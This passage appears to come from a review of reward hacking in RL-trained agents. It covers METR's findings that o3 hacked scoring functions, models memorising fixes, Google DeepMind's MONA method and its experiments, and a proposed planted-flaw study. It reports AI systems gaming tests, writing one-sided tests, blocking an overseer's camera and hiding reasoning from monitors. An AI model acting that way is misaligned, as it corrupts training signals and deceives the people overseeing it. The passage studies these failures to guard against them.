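They tested the method on a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged the results over ten random seeds. With eight attempts per problem, it scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. A model trained on outcomes alone, with 16 attempts per problem, scored 69.7% and 52.0%. These gains show that a judge's scores can help when outcomes stay dominant. They are weaker evidence for centring itself, and the version without centring did equally well on the 2024 AIME.

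Liu and colleagues, who ran the WebShop experiment, use the judge only to find attempts worth learning from. In each cycle, a copy of the agent trains briefly on the judge's scores and then attempts shopping tasks. The program replaces the judge's scores for those attempts with their actual results. The main agent learns from the results of its own attempts and a few of the copy's most successful ones. The judge's mistakes can waste some of the copy's attempts, but they never add to the main agent's reward.

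With GRPO, this raised success on WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6%, though results varied by four to six points between runs. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of the judge's scores, success was 64.1%, which suggests that the judge led the copy to useful attempts. The paper counts only the main agent's updates, so the cycle requires about twice as many updates as ordinary training.

### Coding agents and their tests

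An agent can exploit an outcome reward by attacking the check that determines it, even though there is no judge to flatter. Coding agents provide the clearest cases because their reward usually comes from a program that they can read, run or predict.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of attempts by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. METR may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked the scoring in every attempt.

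METR suggests the difference arose partly because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Seeing the function makes it easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran the two sets of tasks with different supporting software. METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These are rates for finished models under test. In training, even the lower rate would produce enough hacks for an outcome reward to reinforce. If 0.7% of attempts hack the check and each group has 16 attempts, about one group in ten contains a hack. The danger is greatest on the hardest tasks. Suppose an agent legitimately solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and hacks it seven times in 1,000. Seven of every eight rewarded attempts are then hacks, and GRPO raises each one's probability as much as it would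 a real solution's.

Newer models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Snorkel AI (2026) published examples from Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.8 remarked that it was working on a benchmark task with a deliberately introduced bug, and decided to compare the code with the previous version. Agents in Anthropic's internal tests gained an advantage from version histories in a similar way. GPT-5.5 added alternative names for a setting so that hidden tests would be likely to accept its code. This case is harder to classify because, although the agent was designing for the test as well as the task, flexible code can also help real users.

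Endor Labs, a software security company, confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks (19%). In almost all of these cases, the model reproduced the published fix, which it had memorized from its training data. The 19% therefore mostly measures recall rather than test gaming, and it isn't comparable with METR's figure. These cases do show a limit of outcome checks, because a remembered fix passes the same tests as one the agent worked out.

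Checking steps against a template would catch few of these hacks, because an agent that games a test can still read the code, edit a file and run the tests in the expected order. A step judge is more likely to catch them because it can examine what the edit does, but it has to recognise the hack.

### Training on foresight

Step judges and outcome checks are both vulnerable when an agent can prepare a hack early and collect the reward later. Each step may look acceptable by itself. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get high reward. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to remove the incentive for such strategies even when nobody can detect them.

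Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the total of present and future rewards:

action at step i = argmax E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

MONA drops everything after the current step and adds a different term:

action at step i = argmax (rᵢ + approvalᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but must not see what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer approves actions it expects to be useful later. The agent learns those plans from the overseer's predictions instead of from actual results.

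This resembles potential-based shaping in form, because both attach a number to a step to represent the value of what comes later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best policy under the original reward if the approval perfectly estimated the best result still achievable. If the approval instead equaled the result expected from an expert taking over after the step, MONA's agent would do at least as well as the expert.

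Potential-based shaping and MONA differ in what happens when the estimate of a step's value is wrong. With shaping, errors in the potential cancel over the whole attempt, so the outcome reward eventually corrects for the designer's mistakes. MONA never adds up the later rewards, so the outcome can't correct the overseer's errors, but a bad outcome reward can't override the overseer's judgement either.

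### The control-incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues express the safety argument with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. At each step, the agent's action affects the current situation, which affects the current reward and the next situation. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its training.

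In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize its total later reward. Its first action can affect every later situation and, through those situations, every later reward, so it has an incentive to control them all. If the last reward comes from a sensor, the agent has a reason to interfere with the sensor at the start.

Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count when the agent chooses an action. The action cannot affect either of them through later situations, so by the theorem, the agent has a control incentive over the present situation, reward and approval, but not over anything later. It would therefore gain nothing from setting up a later hack, even if it knew how.

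The theorem leaves one incentive in place, which is to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. It also covers only the agent's incentives, not its behaviour. An agent might happen to carry out the first half of a hack because it looked good for other reasons, or pursue a hack out of habits acquired before this training. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo's earlier criticism that a model trained on short horizons could still learn to plan ahead internally.

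### Agents that write their own tests

The main language-model experiment gave an agent a programming problem in ordinary English. The agent wrote ten tests in the first of two turns and a program in the second. A fixed model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was mostly the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed, and it had ten times the weight of the tests' reward.

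One of the problems is to determine whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then write a program that always answers "True". The program would pass all ten tests but be useless, because it gives the same answer for every triangle.

Suppose the agent's program passes 60% of the tests when they are honest and varied, and all of them when they are one-sided. Perfect ratings for the tests add 0.1 in both cases, so the total rewards are 0.7 and 1.1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing turn with the total, so it favours one-sided tests. MONA credits that turn with only the 0.1, which is the same in both cases, so it gives the agent no reason to choose one-sided tests.

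Farquhar and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model ten times with each method, using different random seeds and the same rewards. The agents given ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. They earned a high measured reward, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agents trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. Agents in both groups tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

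A judge assessed the ordinary agent's first step, and its verdicts were accurate about what they covered. But the reward from the second step also counted toward the first and outweighed those verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that combining step rewards with ordinary training encourages a process that both looks good and earns a high outcome reward, which leaves room for strategies that an overseer can't recognise as bad.

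The set-up was artificial. Attempts had only two steps. The model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this affected which strategies the model explored.

### Blocking the camera

In a small grid world that allows longer attempts, an agent can push two blocks, and a camera monitors a hole in one corner. Each block that falls into the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want the agent to push in one block, which the camera then detects, ending the attempt. But the agent can push a block into the camera's line of sight and then put both blocks in the hole. The second block is worth 1 point, so the trick raises the total reward as long as it adds fewer than 100 steps.

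A standard algorithm, rather than a language model, computed the best policy for a chosen horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues defined approval as the value of each situation to an agent that behaves as intended.

The agent pushed in a single block when its horizon was one step, which is MONA, but learned to block the camera when its horizon was longer. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent became less reliable, and the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task. Even with large errors, there was still some horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

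Changing the horizon therefore trades competence against safety, though a developer would need to know which horizon to choose. The experiment also made the overseer's job easy, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. A real overseer has to judge actions without such a policy.

### When approval comes from results

The easiest way to supply the approval is to base it on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a simulated loan task. The agent first summarised an application, then had to decide whether to lend without using the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time.

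The researchers tested whether nationality mattered by changing only the nationality on each application. This greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected the MONA agent's. They then replaced the overseer's approval with a measure of how good a frozen model's decision was when it finished the task from the agent's summary. The agents were still trained one step at a time, yet their decisions came to depend on nationality again. An agent can learn to steer the frozen model through its summary, even though the frozen model can't collude with it.

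This makes many of the step rewards that are easiest to produce unsuitable for MONA, including those calculated by restarting an agent partway through a task and measuring how often it succeeds. These scores depend on outcomes, so any flaw in the outcome check affects the reward for every step.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the alternatives by safety. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right more often, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent without seeing what the agent does next. Asking a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans. But traders who foresee a hack may bet on its high reward without mentioning the hack.

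A template also meets the basic requirement, because the designer writes it before the agent acts. SRL, which rewards a model for matching an expert's next action, already trains on one step at a time, so it gives an agent no reason to prepare a later hack. But unlike MONA's overseer, SRL can't reward an action that is better than the expert's. Adding a template match to an outcome reward and training on the total restores the incentive to prepare later hacks.

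### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, an agent could use its second turn to write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is also hacking in a single step. Developers can make steps smaller so that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately, but an overseer who misjudges individual steps will still train the agent badly.

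MONA also makes it harder for agents to learn good strategies that surprise people. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because it puzzled expert players when AlphaGo made it. An overseer can't approve a move whose value nobody can foresee. In Go this would be a pure loss. Where the outcome check has flaws, though, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands might be brilliant or might be a hack, and MONA avoids the hacks by giving up the brilliant strategies as well.

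Another experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion, because the agents didn't end up colluding under ordinary training. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the lack of collusion on difficulties with the training set-up.

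Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' hacks. They suggested more monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't follow. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to find them all. Penalising an agent for suspicious reasoning can teach it to conceal that reasoning, so a monitor that detects hacks well may stop doing so once it becomes part of the reward.

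### Planting flaws in each reward

The existing experiments don't show which reward is safest under strong optimisation, because each one studies a different flaw. Researchers could compare the rewards fairly on a simulated refund desk where they plant the flaws themselves and keep a hidden record of what each customer should have received.

Each reward would need a flaw that an agent can exploit in one step. The outcome check might accept a refund marked as paid when no money has moved. The template might accept an identity check with the answers left blank, and the step judge might overrate a well-written explanation. All the rewards would also share a flaw that takes two steps to exploit. The agent would write down the amount owed early in each task, and the final check would compare the payment with that note instead of with the order. The researchers would adjust the flaws until the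 untrained agent found each one about once in 1,000 attempts, so that no reward was easier to exploit at the start of training.

The researchers would then train copies of the agent in six ways: on an outcome reward, on an outcome reward with a KL penalty, on a template match plus the outcome, on a judge's score plus the outcome, on a judge's score given only for credited answers, and with MONA using the same judge. They would train far past the point where developers normally stop, and repeat the training with larger models. At regular intervals, they would compare the measured reward with the hidden record.

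The two-step flaw would distinguish between the competing explanations. If judging each step protects an agent, the copy trained on the judge's score plus the outcome should not falsify the note. If the horizon matters instead, that copy should learn to falsify the note, and only the MONA copy should keep it accurate. The test-writing experiment suggests that the horizon matters, but it used only two-step tasks and one small model. On the one-step flaws, MONA should do no better than its judge.

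The researchers should record the worst losses as well as the number of hacks, because one refund of a million pounds can do more harm than a thousand small errors. They should also give the logs to auditors who don't know about the planted flaws and see which hacks they notice, since developers can correct those. They should compare copies of the agent that serve the same number of customers correctly, because an agent can avoid exploiting any flaws by refusing every refund.
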